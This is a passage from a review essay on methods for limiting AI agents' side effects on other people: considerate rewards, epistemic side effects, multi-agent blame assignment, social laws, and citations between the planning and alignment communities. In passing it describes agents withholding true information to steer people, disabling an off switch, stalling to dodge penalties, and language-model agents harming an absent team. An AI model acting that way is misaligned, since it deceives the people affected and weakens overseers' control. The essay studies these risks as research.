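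The simplest version of the future-task reward is a special case of this method. The two rewards are the same when there is no discounting, α₁ is 1, and the only value functions are those of the acting agent. In a deterministic world, the third rule likewise matches the future-task reward that uses the starting state as its baseline.

The method introduces a new problem, because the agent can avoid a penalty by never finishing if others can expect only negative rewards. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this can't happen if there is no discounting, some policy is certain to finish, and every step has a negative reward for the agent, because its losses would grow without limit if it never finished. They didn't rule it out for other kinds of task.

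### The kitchen tests

Alamdari and colleagues tested the expected-return rule in a kitchen that two agents use one after the other, with both caring coefficients set to 1. They compared it with an unmodified agent and with an agent based on the work of Krakovna and colleagues. This second agent tried to leave the kitchen in a good state for the next task, but assumed that it would do that task itself. The comparison therefore shows the effect of considering another agent's abilities. It doesn't test Krakovna and colleagues' full future-task method, because the second agent left out that method's baseline.

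The table gives the extra steps each agent needed compared with doing its task from the initial state without considering anyone else. The first number is for the acting agent and the second is for the next agent.

| Test | Unmodified agent | Agent that considers its own abilities | Agent that considers the next agent's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
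| Salt | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad test, the unmodified agent left the fridge open and ruined the food, while the other two agents took one extra step to close it. These two agents behaved identically because the two cooks had the same abilities, so planning for oneself worked as well as planning for someone else.

In the peanut test, the next cook had an allergy. Wiping the kitchen took one step and would have been enough for the acting agent, but the next cook needed it disinfected, which took two. In the salt test, a small version of the high-shelf problem, a tall agent that considered only its own abilities could put the salt on the top shelf, so the shorter cook needed an extra step. In the last test, both considerate agents turned on an oven they didn't need, saving the next cook two steps of preheating.

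Another experiment varied α₂ in a small world with a single key to a factory. When α₂ was 0, the agent left with the key, so nobody else could work there. With a slightly higher α₂, it returned the key before leaving and lost little or no reward. At still higher values, it carried materials to the factory for the next agent, but it lost more reward by doing this than the next agent gained, so their average reward fell.

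A designer can also give each person a different coefficient. In one example, an agent can take a short cut through a garden, which costs the gardener 20. The agent tramples the plants if the gardener's coefficient is 0 and walks round if it is 1. If the coefficient is 10, the agent spends 50 on a fence, because preventing the next passer-by from doing the same damage is worth 10 × 20 = 200. Extra consideration for one person can therefore make life harder for somebody else, since the fence forces the passer-by to take the longer path too.

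The designer can also reward the agent for leaving others able to start particular tasks, regardless of what those tasks are worth to them. In a test of this version, five people might need the key to a mail room, but some couldn't enter the rooms where the agent might leave it. With the coefficient α₂ set to 1, the agent left the key in the nearest room, where two of them could get it. With α₂ at 5, it chose a room open to four, and with α₂ at 25, it walked to a distant common area open to all five. Ignoring discounting, a coefficient of 25 makes access for the fifth person worth up to five extra steps.

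### Side effects on what people believe

An agent can also harm people by changing what they know. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) defined an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective didn't specify. An agent may leave people with a false belief, for instance by moving something without their knowledge. It may also leave them ignorant, or do harm by revealing something true, such as plans for a surprise party.

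They adapted the reward from *Be Considerate* for a person who can't see everything. Such a person's prospects depend on what they have observed as well as on the actual state, so the value function becomes V(h, s), where h is the history of their observations. When the robot finishes, it receives

α₁ r + γ α₂ E[V(h, s′)],

where r is its own reward for the last step.

They tested this in a kitchen where a person can't see into closed cupboards or watch the robot work. The robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, without knowing which the person will want next. The table shows how much reward the person lost because of the robot's actions.

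| Test | Unmodified robot | Robot that assumes the person sees everything | Robot that considers what the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the person wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: the person wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: as A, but the person checks only one cupboard | Can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| D: a sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: a cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

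In the first three tests, the unmodified robot put everything in the cupboard that was quickest for itself. The robot that assumed the person could see everything chose the cupboard nearest to the person. Only the third robot put each thing back where the person expected it, which took it four extra steps. In test D, the third robot also walked round the warning sign, while the others knocked it over and the person slipped.

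Test E is more troubling because the robot earns its reward by hiding something true. An open cupboard shows the person that there is food but not that it has expired, so they eat it and become ill. The considerate robot predicts this and closes the door to prevent it. That seems harmless in a kitchen, but the same incentive could lead an assistant to withhold news from people to steer their choices. Klassen and colleagues recognised that their method represents beliefs only indirectly and can't penalise a false belief in itself. They also had to write the person's possible policies by hand.

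### The same method as pluralistic alignment

The group later presented the method as a contribution to alignment in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), which describes negative side effects as arguably a symptom of poor alignment. Pluralistic alignment means making an AI system's behaviour fit the differing values of many people. The paper uses the 2022 reward under a new name and repeats the garden example instead of reporting new experiments.

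The 2022 paper said an agent should not impede others' wellbeing or agency. The 2024 paper says a well-aligned agent should pursue its goals in a way that helps to maximise everyone's combined welfare, and should protect other people's agency as a means to that end. This is much more demanding. An agent following the 2024 definition might restrict someone's options if doing so helped the group, whereas a planner that counts goal side effects would count the restriction against a plan whenever it blocked a listed goal.

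The paper suggests that a designer could also promote fairness by giving larger caring coefficients to the people who are worst off, or by letting a group vote on a shared value function. The researchers acknowledged that this did not settle how to define pluralistic alignment for agents.

### Whose goals count, and when

All these methods assess what other agents can do after the acting agent has finished. The preprint by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) also included a version of its reward for agents that act at the same time, but the planner has no equivalent.

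The planner also checks each goal separately. Suppose a kitchen has two eggs, and two roommates each need one. If the robot uses one egg, either roommate can still cook, so there is no goal side effect on either of them, even though they can't both cook. Klassen and colleagues called their approach "somewhat myopic" because it doesn't consider sequences of future goals.

Someone also has to supply the goals. The tall robot will keep the screwdriver within reach only if the list includes a shorter person who might need it. Klassen and colleagues warned that protecting the listed goals could lead a robot to disturb more of its surroundings and block unlisted goals. Similarly, a planner will count disabling the robot's off switch as a goal side effect only if the list includes the owner switching the robot off. AUP penalises the ability the robot gains by disabling the switch even if that goal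 isn't listed, provided the designer has chosen a suitable baseline and auxiliary rewards.

An agent might learn what people want instead. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested using human feedback to learn which future tasks matter, and Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith suggested inferring people's rewards from their behaviour. Alamdari and colleagues also discussed a method by Du and co-workers that rewards an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, so it doesn't need to know the person's goal. The method sometimes worked better than guessing the goal, but the assistant may increase the person's control over things they don't care about.

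Even accurate value functions are hard to combine, because people may measure their rewards on different scales. If one person's rewards run from 0 to 1,000 and another's from 0 to 10, an average will mostly reflect the first person's rewards. Alamdari and colleagues suggested correcting for these differences with the caring coefficients, but thought the right ones might be difficult to find. Under the worst-case rule, one very unlikely value function can determine the result if its values are low enough.

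The same methods can also restrict people. A planner that can identify which goals an action blocks can also search for actions that block as many as possible. Planning researchers had already studied a similar problem, Stackelberg planning, in which one agent tries to maximize the cost of another's plan. With the reward from *Be Considerate*, a designer could make an agent hinder somebody by giving that person a negative caring coefficient. Both papers warned about such uses, but neither offered a technical safeguard.

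### Later work on people's abilities

Alignment researchers also developed a measure of people's own abilities, called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive if switching it on leaves people no worse at achieving any of a chosen set of goals than they would have been with it off. This closely resembles having no goal side effects, but it compares having the AI on with having it off, rather than the states before and after a plan. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally analysed non-obstruction alongside other ways for people to stay in control of an AI, such as being able to tell it to shut down.

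Newer impact penalties could also take people's abilities into account. For example, the overseers' scores in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* could measure what other people can do, if somebody knew how to calculate that.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes an agent that protects other people's future with a veto instead of a weighted reward. The agent scores each action from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more harm to the recipient now and later. If any action scores at least 1/2, the agent must choose among those that do. When an action affects several people, the lowest score counts. In the simulation, people ask for water, and the agent has two steps to bring it. If the water is poisoned, the agent can't spend a step on its own task, because it would then have no time to replace the water and deliver it.

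With a fixed caring coefficient, a large enough reward for the agent's own task can outweigh any harm to others. The paper proves that a fixed penalty works only if the agent's own rewards have an upper limit and the penalty is large enough, whereas the veto works however large those rewards become. In its tests, the protected agents caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But the guarantee requires a correct model of each action's effects and a fixed list of the situations that matter, which had 27 entries for this small world.

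## Side effects when several agents act at once

Methods that protect other people's later abilities, such as Klassen and colleagues' planner, assume that one agent acts and the others act afterwards. In a warehouse, dozens of robots may act at the same time. Actions that are harmless individually can cause harm when combined, and a method that checks one robot at a time will miss this harm.

### Two shelves in one corridor

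In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) simulated painting robots that share narrow corridors with people. A corridor becomes congested only when more than one robot enters it, and the penalty for congestion is 5, or 10 if a person is nearby.

Suppose two warehouse robots each have to carry a large shelf to a counter while someone is working in the corridor. For each robot, the corridor route has a cost of 10 and the way round has a cost of 14. The table shows what happens if having both shelves in the corridor adds a penalty of 10.

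| Robot A | Robot B | Cost of both tasks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Corridor | 20 | 10 |
| Corridor | Way round | 24 | 0 |
| Way round | Corridor | 24 | 0 |
| Way round | Way round | 28 | 0 |

Ideally, exactly one robot would go round, but robots that plan separately can't reliably arrange this. If each robot's model leaves out the other, the corridor looks safe and both use it. If each assumes the other will be in the corridor, both go round and the team spends 4 more than necessary. A designer who tests the robots one at a time won't notice the problem.

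### Agents that help or hinder each other

In multi-agent research, *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) used side effects to distinguish two kinds of setting. In a task-oriented domain, an agent doing its own tasks neither helps nor hinders anyone else. For example, a postman can deliver a colleague's letter only if the colleague hands it over. In a state-oriented domain, agents change a shared world, so they can obstruct one another or accidentally achieve one another's goals.

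Their example is a couple with one car. On a weekday, each spouse's best plan is to drive to work, but they can't both take the car. At the weekend, the husband wants to do carpentry in the garage and the wife wants to drive to a baseball game. When she leaves, she frees the garage for him, although neither of them planned that.

Compatible goals don't guarantee an agreement. In one puzzle with stacked blocks, each of two agents could reach its goal alone at a cost of 2, but every joint plan that satisfied both goals cost at least 8. At least one agent would therefore do worse than it would alone, so it would refuse.

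Where agreement is possible, Zlotkin and Rosenschein had the agents negotiate a joint plan and draw lots for its roles. If one plan has roles that cost 6 and 3, and another has two roles that cost 5 each, agents with equal stand-alone costs choose the first plan, and each has an expected cost of 4.5. The warehouse robots could likewise draw lots for the corridor, and each would have an expected cost of 12.

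But the robots have no reason to negotiate, because both can reach the counter through the corridor at a cost of 10. Only the worker is worse off, and the theory covers side effects on the goals of the negotiating agents, which don't include the worker. A designer could represent the worker's interest as a limit on how many robots may use the corridor at once. Zlotkin and Rosenschein analysed shared resources with such a limit, where each unit of time an agent waits adds 1 to its cost. The second robot would then wait for the first to pass if that took less than 4 units, since going round would add more to its cost.

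### Laws that everyone follows

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a planned Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots that members of the department would program individually. No single programmer could control all the robots, a central arbiter might be swamped with requests, and robots that negotiated at every corridor might get little else done. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed reducing conflicts with social laws, which are restrictions that every robot obeys. For example, if all robots keep to the right, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

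Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), each of which forbids action a in any state where φ is true. The designer also chooses a set of important states. A law is useful if an agent in any important state has a legal plan that will take it to any other important state, whatever the other agents do. A ban on all movement prevents every collision but is not useful by this definition.

The choice of traffic law can greatly change how far robots on a grid must travel. Under the simplest law, every robot follows one winding loop through all the squares. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but on a grid of 100 by 100 a robot may travel almost 10,000 steps to reach a neighbouring square. Another law, also without sensors, lets each of up to 99 robots reach any single destination within 400 steps, but a robot with several destinations may need more than one circuit to reach them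 all.

In the warehouse, a law could forbid robots to carry a large shelf into a corridor that already contains one. The robots would need to be able to see into the corridor, and they would need a rule for when two arrive together. A law that always sends robot B the long way round needs no sensors, but it wastes 4 units whenever robot A is idle.

Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Shoham and Tennenholtz thought this was tolerable because designers work out the laws only once, in advance. The original definition also protects only the agents' own goals. Later researchers let designers add other objectives, which could include keeping a corridor open, but designers still have to think of each objective themselves.

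Tennenholtz (1998) identified another weakness. The theory assumes that agents obey the social law, but if they have different designers, some may find it irrational to do so. A more recent paper, *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026), covers settings where chance affects the outcome.

### Dividing the blame

Rustagi and Saisubramanian let the robots start without any knowledge of the harm they cause together. Their method assumes that the robots' tasks are independent, that a robot acting alone causes little or no harm, and that the side effects don't stop anyone from finishing. It has four steps:

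1. Each robot plans its own task separately.
2. A central monitor examines the combined plans and calculates one joint penalty.
3. The central process divides this penalty among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again on its own, putting its task first and its share of the penalty second.

To divide the penalty, the central process considers what would have happened if one robot had done something different and the others had not. It varies only the features that cause the harm and that this robot controls, such as the size of its shelf. Let P be the joint penalty, Pᵢ the lowest penalty that robot i could have achieved by such a change, and P_max the highest possible penalty. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the robot's score is

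bᵢ = ½ (P_max + P − Pᵢ),

and its blame is its share of the total score, multiplied by the penalty:

Bᵢ = P × bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ.

In the corridor, P and P_max are both 10. Either robot could have reduced the penalty to 0 by carrying a small shelf, so each scores 10 and receives a blame of 5. If there is a third robot elsewhere in the building, whose choices make no difference to the corridor, it scores 5 and the blame becomes 4, 4 and 2. So the formula gives a bystander a reason to change its behaviour, though a weaker one than it gives the other two.

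If both robots are blamed equally and each has a slack of 5, both will take the detour to avoid the blame, and the team's total will again be 28 instead of 24. Rustagi and Saisubramanian ranked the robots by blame and let only some of them replan, because changing every robot in a large system is impractical. In this example, that would also produce the best outcome, since one robot would take the detour and the other would stay in the corridor.

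The blame values apply only to the original plans, so robots that leave one corridor might block another. The researchers therefore also trained a model to predict each robot's penalty in situations that had not yet occurred.

The experiments tested the method in three simulated settings, with five layouts of each. Underwater robots carrying chemical samples could damage coral if several came close to it. Kitchen robots had to keep soup ingredients away from smelly garbage bins, and warehouse robots could block narrow corridors with large shelves. In teams of 25, the method reduced side effects without changing most of the robots' plans. When half of each team replanned, it also did better than the alternatives across a range of team sizes. Some harm remained even when every robot replanned, because completing their tasks took priority over avoiding side effects.

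The simulated penalty does not fully match the problem. It grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so an eleventh robot in a corridor adds little to the harm done by ten. This also means that the first robot adds the most harm, but the method is meant for cases where one robot does almost no harm and adding a second causes the harm.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran two real robots on a small delivery course where some side effects were unavoidable. The table compares two alternatives with the version that uses the prediction model and is also trained on counterfactual cases. One alternative adapts the reward from *Be Considerate* to agents that act at the same time. The other, called difference reward, is based on how the joint penalty would differ if a given robot had behaved differently.

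| Method | States with a side effect, two real robots | Minutes to solve for 100 simulated robots (underwater, kitchen, warehouse) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40.33% | Not reported |
| Considerate reward, adapted | 46.83% | 1.1, 121.3, 9.1 |
| Difference reward | 38.86% | 2.9, 174.4, 10.0 |
| Blame assignment with prediction | 10.33% | 5.7, 288, 19.0 |

The reduction on real robots is large, but it comes from tests of two robots on one map. The considerate reward's poor result is weak evidence about the original method, which its designers built for agents that take turns.

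### Choosing actions together

Choudhury and colleagues instead have each robot learn its own task first. Each robot then sends its neighbours a list of the actions it could take without exceeding its slack, and the group picks the combination with the lowest expected penalty. Two robots at a corridor could therefore agree that only one should go round. The researchers pointed out that by coordinating, agents may be able to avoid a side effect that one agent can't avoid alone.

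When six robots pushed boxes on noisy floors, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects. Robots that split each penalty equally without communicating removed about 50% and sacrificed more of their own performance. The best result was a 90% reduction with seven robots, which used 36% of their permitted slack on average.

The robots learned the penalties from simulated human approval, which the researchers assumed was error-free. Real people would have to judge combinations of actions, which multiply quickly. Five painting robots with five actions each have 3,125 possible combinations at each moment. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also objected that this kind of joint optimisation becomes intractable for large teams. Choudhury and colleagues tested at most seven robots.

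### When other agents are part of the background

Impact penalties in alignment research mostly measure one agent's effects and treat all other agents as part of the environment. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, treated other agents' irreversible actions as environmental events. This approach works for a robot near a customer who is eating sushi, but it can give a badly inaccurate measure of harm that several robots cause together.

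Suppose both robots enter the corridor at the same moment, and each has a stepwise penalty for blocking it. If robot A had waited, robot B alone would have left room for the worker, so A receives the full penalty of 10. By the same reasoning, B also receives 10, so the team's penalties total 20 for a harm of 10. When three robots enter together, the corridor would still have been blocked if any one of them had waited, so none of them is penalized.

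Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately used a similar gap in their asteroid scheme. Warehouse robots could accidentally produce an unwanted joint effect in the same way.

The designer could close this gap with a baseline for the whole team, comparing what all three robots did with what would have happened if none of them had acted. This gives a joint penalty of 10, which Rustagi and Saisubramanian's formula could divide into three equal shares. However, a fourth robot at the far end of the building would receive as much blame as the three in the corridor, because none of the four could have cleared the corridor alone. This problem did not arise in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's own tests, because every additional robot raised the penalty.

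The team would also need a safe default, because robots that stop in the corridor with their shelves block it for longer.

Blame assignment relies on a monitor that must be given the harmful combinations in advance, either by its designers or through human feedback. Alignment research might help to fill this gap, because a general impact penalty on the team's joint behaviour could score harms that nobody listed. The penalty would have to account for the worker's access to the corridor, though, and ignore the shelves that the robots have to move.

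Both 2024 methods also assume that the agents cooperate, which is doubtful when they belong to different owners. Amodei and colleagues suggested encouraging agents to act so that an observer can easily infer their goals, an untested idea that might help here. For example, a robot that can tell its neighbour is heading for the corridor can take another route without any central process.

Cooperation within a team doesn't protect people outside it. The language-model agents in *The Helpful Agent Problem* often harmed an absent team by helping each other, and a penalty for this harm only partly prevented it.

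## Who cites whom, and what was invented twice

Planning papers on side effects often cite relative reachability and AUP. Alignment papers seem to cite little planning work beyond Zhang, Durfee and Singh's (2018) paper on asking permission. For several years alignment researchers had almost nothing else from planning to cite, so this imbalance is only weak evidence that they ignore planning research.

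### Counting the citations

The count below uses fourteen papers, seven from each community. The planning papers are Zhang and colleagues' paper (2018), the multi-objective paper (2020), the survey (first posted in 2020), the journal paper (2022), Klassen and colleagues' planner (2022), *Be Considerate* (2022) and the blame-assignment paper (2024). The alignment papers are "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Armstrong and Levinstein's paper (2017), the papers on relative reachability (2018), AUP (2019), future tasks (2020) and SafeLife (2020), and the review of impact regularizers (2021).

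A citation counts as possible if the cited paper first appeared in an earlier calendar year. A revised paper counts under the year of its revision. The two oldest alignment papers predate all seven planning papers, so they could not have cited them. Five of the planning papers are included only as papers that others could have cited.

| Citing paper | Possible citations of the other community | Actual citations |
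|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability (alignment, revised 2019) | 1 | 1: Zhang 2018 |
| AUP (alignment, 2019) | 1 | 1: Zhang 2018 |
| Future tasks (alignment, 2020) | 1 | 1: Zhang 2018 |
| SafeLife (alignment, 2020) | 1 | 1: Zhang 2018 |
| Review of impact regularizers (alignment, 2021) | 3 | 3: Zhang 2018, the multi-objective paper, the survey |
| Survey (planning, revised 2021) | 6 | 5: all except Armstrong and Levinstein |
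| Blame assignment (planning, 2024) | 7 | 1: future tasks |

The alignment papers made all seven of their possible citations, while the planning papers made six of thirteen. The rule about years slightly raises the alignment papers' share, because neither of the 2020 alignment papers cites the multi-objective paper or the survey, which both came out that year. Counting those four citations as possible gives seven of eleven. The survey also doesn't cite the 2021 review, and counting that citation gives six of fourteen for the planning papers.

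These totals are too small to show that alignment researchers read the other field's work more thoroughly than planning researchers do. One planning paper from 2024 accounts for most of the missing citations to alignment work, and other planning papers did better. The 2021 version of *Be Considerate*, by Alamdari and colleagues, cites at least four of the six alignment papers then available. Klassen and colleagues named three alignment methods as the inspiration for their planner. The fourteen papers are also well known, and less prominent work may follow a different pattern.

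The papers' dates are more informative than the citation totals. Krakovna and Turner both cited the only one of these planning papers that existed when they wrote their first papers on impact penalties. By 2021 more had appeared, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* cites the survey, the multi-objective paper and both of Zhang and colleagues' papers on querying.

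Later papers don't fit the simple pattern either. *Expectation Alignment*, a 2024 paper on misspecified rewards, cites Zhang and colleagues, the survey, Klassen and colleagues' planner and their work on epistemic side effects. But it is a weak test of the pattern, because it deals with people and agents that have different models, which is also an interest of the planning community. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, from November 2026, discusses work from both communities.

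Some planning researchers now cite less alignment work. Rustagi and Saisubramanian cite the future-task paper but not Amodei, Armstrong or Turner. Their question came from within planning, where the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues had listed side effects in multi-agent systems as an open problem and noted that solving it would require identifying which agent's actions caused the harm. The 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment by Alamdari and colleagues addresses alignment researchers directly but cites none of the seven alignment papers. It has only eight references and points readers to the group's 2022 paper for related work.

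### What each side does with the other's work

The alignment papers mostly mention Zhang and colleagues to explain why they took another approach. Krakovna and colleagues called the querying method promising but "not general" in its present form because it relies on state features, and added in the future-task paper that supplying those features increases the burden on the reward designer. Turner and colleagues described the method as a whitelist of constraints and objected that designers may be unable to specify all the relevant ones. That objection is less accurate, because Zhang and colleagues' agent locks every feature it is unsure about, so someone has to provide the features but doesn't have to list what is forbidden.

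The planning survey treats alignment work in much the same way. It points out that relative reachability is hard to apply beyond gridworlds, which Krakovna and colleagues had acknowledged, and that the results depend heavily on the baseline. But it also adopts some of the alignment community's vocabulary. For systems with several components, it suggests checking how an "impact regularizer" in one component affects the others.

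The imbalance is clearest in the experiments. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a modified form of relative reachability in their journal paper, and *Be Considerate* includes an agent based on Krakovna and colleagues' work. None of the five alignment papers in the table tested a planning method. In SafeLife, for example, Turner and colleagues compared AUP only with other agents that learned by trial and error. A practical reason is that Zhang and colleagues' agent gets answers from a person, so it is hard to compare fairly with an agent that gets none.

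One alignment paper did build on the querying idea. Lindner and colleagues suggested that a high impact penalty could prompt the agent to ask the designer for feedback, instead of just lowering the agent's reward. They cited Zhang and colleagues as an example of learning which side effects people mind. In the rug example, the robot would calculate that crossing the rug makes half of all states unreachable, and would stop to ask the owner whether that is acceptable. Lindner and colleagues thought this could help when the task reward conflicts with the penalty, but they didn't test it.

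Schimpf and Fluri knew of planning approaches but did not cover them. They counted about ten ways to reduce side effects, including human feedback and environment shaping, but analysed only relative reachability, AUP and future tasks, which they thought represented the state of the art.

In the comments on their post, readers approached two ideas that planning researchers had already developed, but nobody mentioned the earlier papers. One reader proposed that when a task seems to require a high-impact action, the AI should stop and report to a human supervisor, who could permit the side effect. Another replied that almost every decision has conflicting outcomes, so the AI might refer nearly everything to people. Zhang and colleagues had addressed the same worry in 2018 with an algorithm that picks out the few questions worth asking. The first reader then suggested that the AI could learn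 to predict the supervisor's rulings and act alone when it was confident enough. In 2020, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein had trained a model to predict people's objections.

### What Weld and Etzioni had already noticed

None of the seven papers in the table cites Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper on safe planning, even though it anticipated several later discussions.

Amodei and colleagues cited Weld and Etzioni's paper in 2016, in a passage on earlier calls for safety research. They described it as a proposal to formalise Asimov's first law, mainly within classical planning, but didn't use it in their discussion of side effects. Krakovna and Turner both cited Amodei and colleagues, so they could have followed the reference. Nothing in their papers suggests that they did, so parallel invention is the best description unless other evidence turns up. That description may not apply to Klassen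 and colleagues, who work in the same tradition as Weld and Etzioni and whose work is not among the citing papers in the table.

The first similarity is the point of comparison. Weld and Etzioni's agent compares against the state of the world when it receives a command, while Krakovna and colleagues' starting-state baseline is the state when the agent was deployed. The two are the same for a robot that does one task. For a robot that has worked in a house for a year, Weld and Etzioni's rule stops counting yesterday's damage as soon as the owner gives a new command. A baseline fixed at deployment still counts that damage, but it also counts everything the family has changed since deployment.

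Weld and Etzioni also saw the problem that Krakovna and colleagues later called interference. Weld and Etzioni's agent normally doesn't clean up after others, but they considered adding a term to each constraint to specify whether it covers changes made by the agent, by a particular person such as Sam, or by everyone. They saw that an agent told to clean up after everyone might undo changes that people wanted. The robot in the sushi restaurant makes a similar mistake.

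In the 1994 case, however, the designer has asked the agent to tidy up after other people, whereas the sushi robot interferes because its penalty compares two states without recording who caused the difference. Weld and Etzioni's planner avoids this by checking only the effects of its own actions. Krakovna and colleagues went further by defining interference formally.

A third similarity is the problem of an agent undoing its own task. Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint gives way to the user's goal only for conditions that the goal logically contradicts. Suppose a user tells a household robot to restore everything it changes, and then asks it to turn on the heating. The goal contradicts "the heating is off" but not "the room is cold", so the robot could satisfy both instructions by leaving the heating on and opening a window to cool the room again.

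This is the offsetting problem in another form. Lindner and colleagues traced it to task rewards that specify when a task is complete but not the consequences that made it worth doing. The heating example has the same gap, since the user wanted a warm room but mentioned only the heating.

Some of the same examples appear in both communities' papers. Weld and Etzioni describe a software agent that deletes irreplaceable files to free disk space, and Krakovna and colleagues warn in both of their papers that an agent removing a computer virus should not delete files unnecessarily. Both groups also mention breaking eggs to make an omelette. These overlaps are weak evidence of borrowing, because the omelette saying is a proverb and deleted files are an obvious example of computer damage.

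Weld and Etzioni used the omelette example to ask how many eggs to break, while Krakovna and colleagues used it to ask whether to allow any irreversible action at all. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues came closer to Weld and Etzioni's question by noting that a reward for reversibility treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire as equally bad. Relative reachability and the future-task reward can distinguish between such harms, so they partly answer how much damage is too much.

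Both communities also rely on people having arranged their surroundings, but they draw different conclusions. Weld and Etzioni noted that people have "stabilized" many environments, for example by adding dishwashers or reversible commands, so an agent can easily clean up after itself. Alignment researchers inferred that large changes are probably unwelcome. Both arguments apply to a kitchen with a dishwasher, but only the second applies to a family photo album, because nobody wants it changed and the damage may be permanent.

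Weld and Etzioni credited Wilensky and Luria with a precursor of dont-disturb, in work on conflicts between goals, and Hammond and colleagues with a precursor of restore, in work on clean-up plans.

### Shared places, mostly separate circles

Saisubramanian worked on the survey at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and later moved to Oregon State University, where Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli did their SafeLife work. Rustagi and Saisubramanian wrote the blame-assignment paper at Oregon State, but it cites nothing by Turner or Tadepalli, so sharing a university did not bring the two lines of work together.

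The acknowledgements suggest that drafts circulated within separate groups. Krakovna's two papers acknowledge Turner, and Turner's two acknowledge Krakovna. Armstrong, Rohin Shah and Carroll Wainwright, one of SafeLife's creators, are also thanked more than once. None of the five alignment papers in the table acknowledges anyone who wrote any of the seven planning papers.

The two communities had a few indirect connections. Turner and colleagues thanked Thomas Dietterich for feedback on the AUP paper, and the planning survey cites Dietterich on why models are always incomplete. Krakovna and colleagues thanked Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the frame problem.

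Conferences gave the two communities more chances to meet. Zhang and colleagues published their querying papers at IJCAI in 2018 and AAAI in 2020. Relative reachability appeared at the IJCAI safety workshop in 2019, and Lindner and colleagues presented their review at a similar workshop at AAAI in 2021. The review covers planning more broadly than the other alignment papers, but this may be because it is a review and came last, not because of where they presented it.

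Funding doesn't divide the communities neatly. Two AI safety organizations, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, supported the first AUP paper. For the SafeLife paper, Turner had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which also supports safety research, but American government agencies funded Tadepalli and Ratzlaff. The Office of Naval Research helped fund both Weld and Etzioni's paper in 1994 and the blame-assignment paper thirty years later.

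The clearest case of safety money reaching a planning researcher is Klassen's funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has supported a great deal of work on AI risk. The Toronto group acknowledged this funding in its 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment. The 2021 version of *Be Considerate* acknowledges Canadian research funding, Microsoft Research and a Chilean grant, but not Open Philanthropy. The group was therefore already working on side effects before that funding appeared in its acknowledgements, so the grant is unlikely to have started the exchange between the two communities.

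### Why the alignment papers cite so little planning

Timing explains most of the gap in the citation table. Four of the five alignment papers date from 2020 or earlier, before most of the planning papers appeared. A better test would use alignment papers written after 2022, which could also have cited Klassen and colleagues' planner, *Be Considerate*, and the journal paper.

The alignment researchers' own explanations account for the lack of experiments. They wanted a penalty that works without a person naming the relevant features, and Zhang and colleagues' method needs those features. This difference in aims doesn't explain why alignment researchers overlooked the querying work when they later discussed human supervision.

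Separate social circles may explain that better. The acknowledgements fit this, but they show only who commented on drafts, and people often read work by researchers they have never met.

None of these reasons explains the neglect of Weld and Etzioni. Three of the five papers cite McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 work on the frame problem, so the alignment researchers were willing to look back further than 1994. Vocabulary may have mattered more. Weld and Etzioni wrote about harm, safety and tidiness under a title about Asimov's law, whereas Zhang and colleagues put "side effects" in the title of their 2018 paper, two years after Amodei and colleagues had popularised the term. A search for that phrase would find the 2018 paper much more easily than the 1994 one. The planning survey and the blame-assignment paper don't cite Weld and Etzioni either, so alignment researchers ignoring planning can't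 be the whole explanation.
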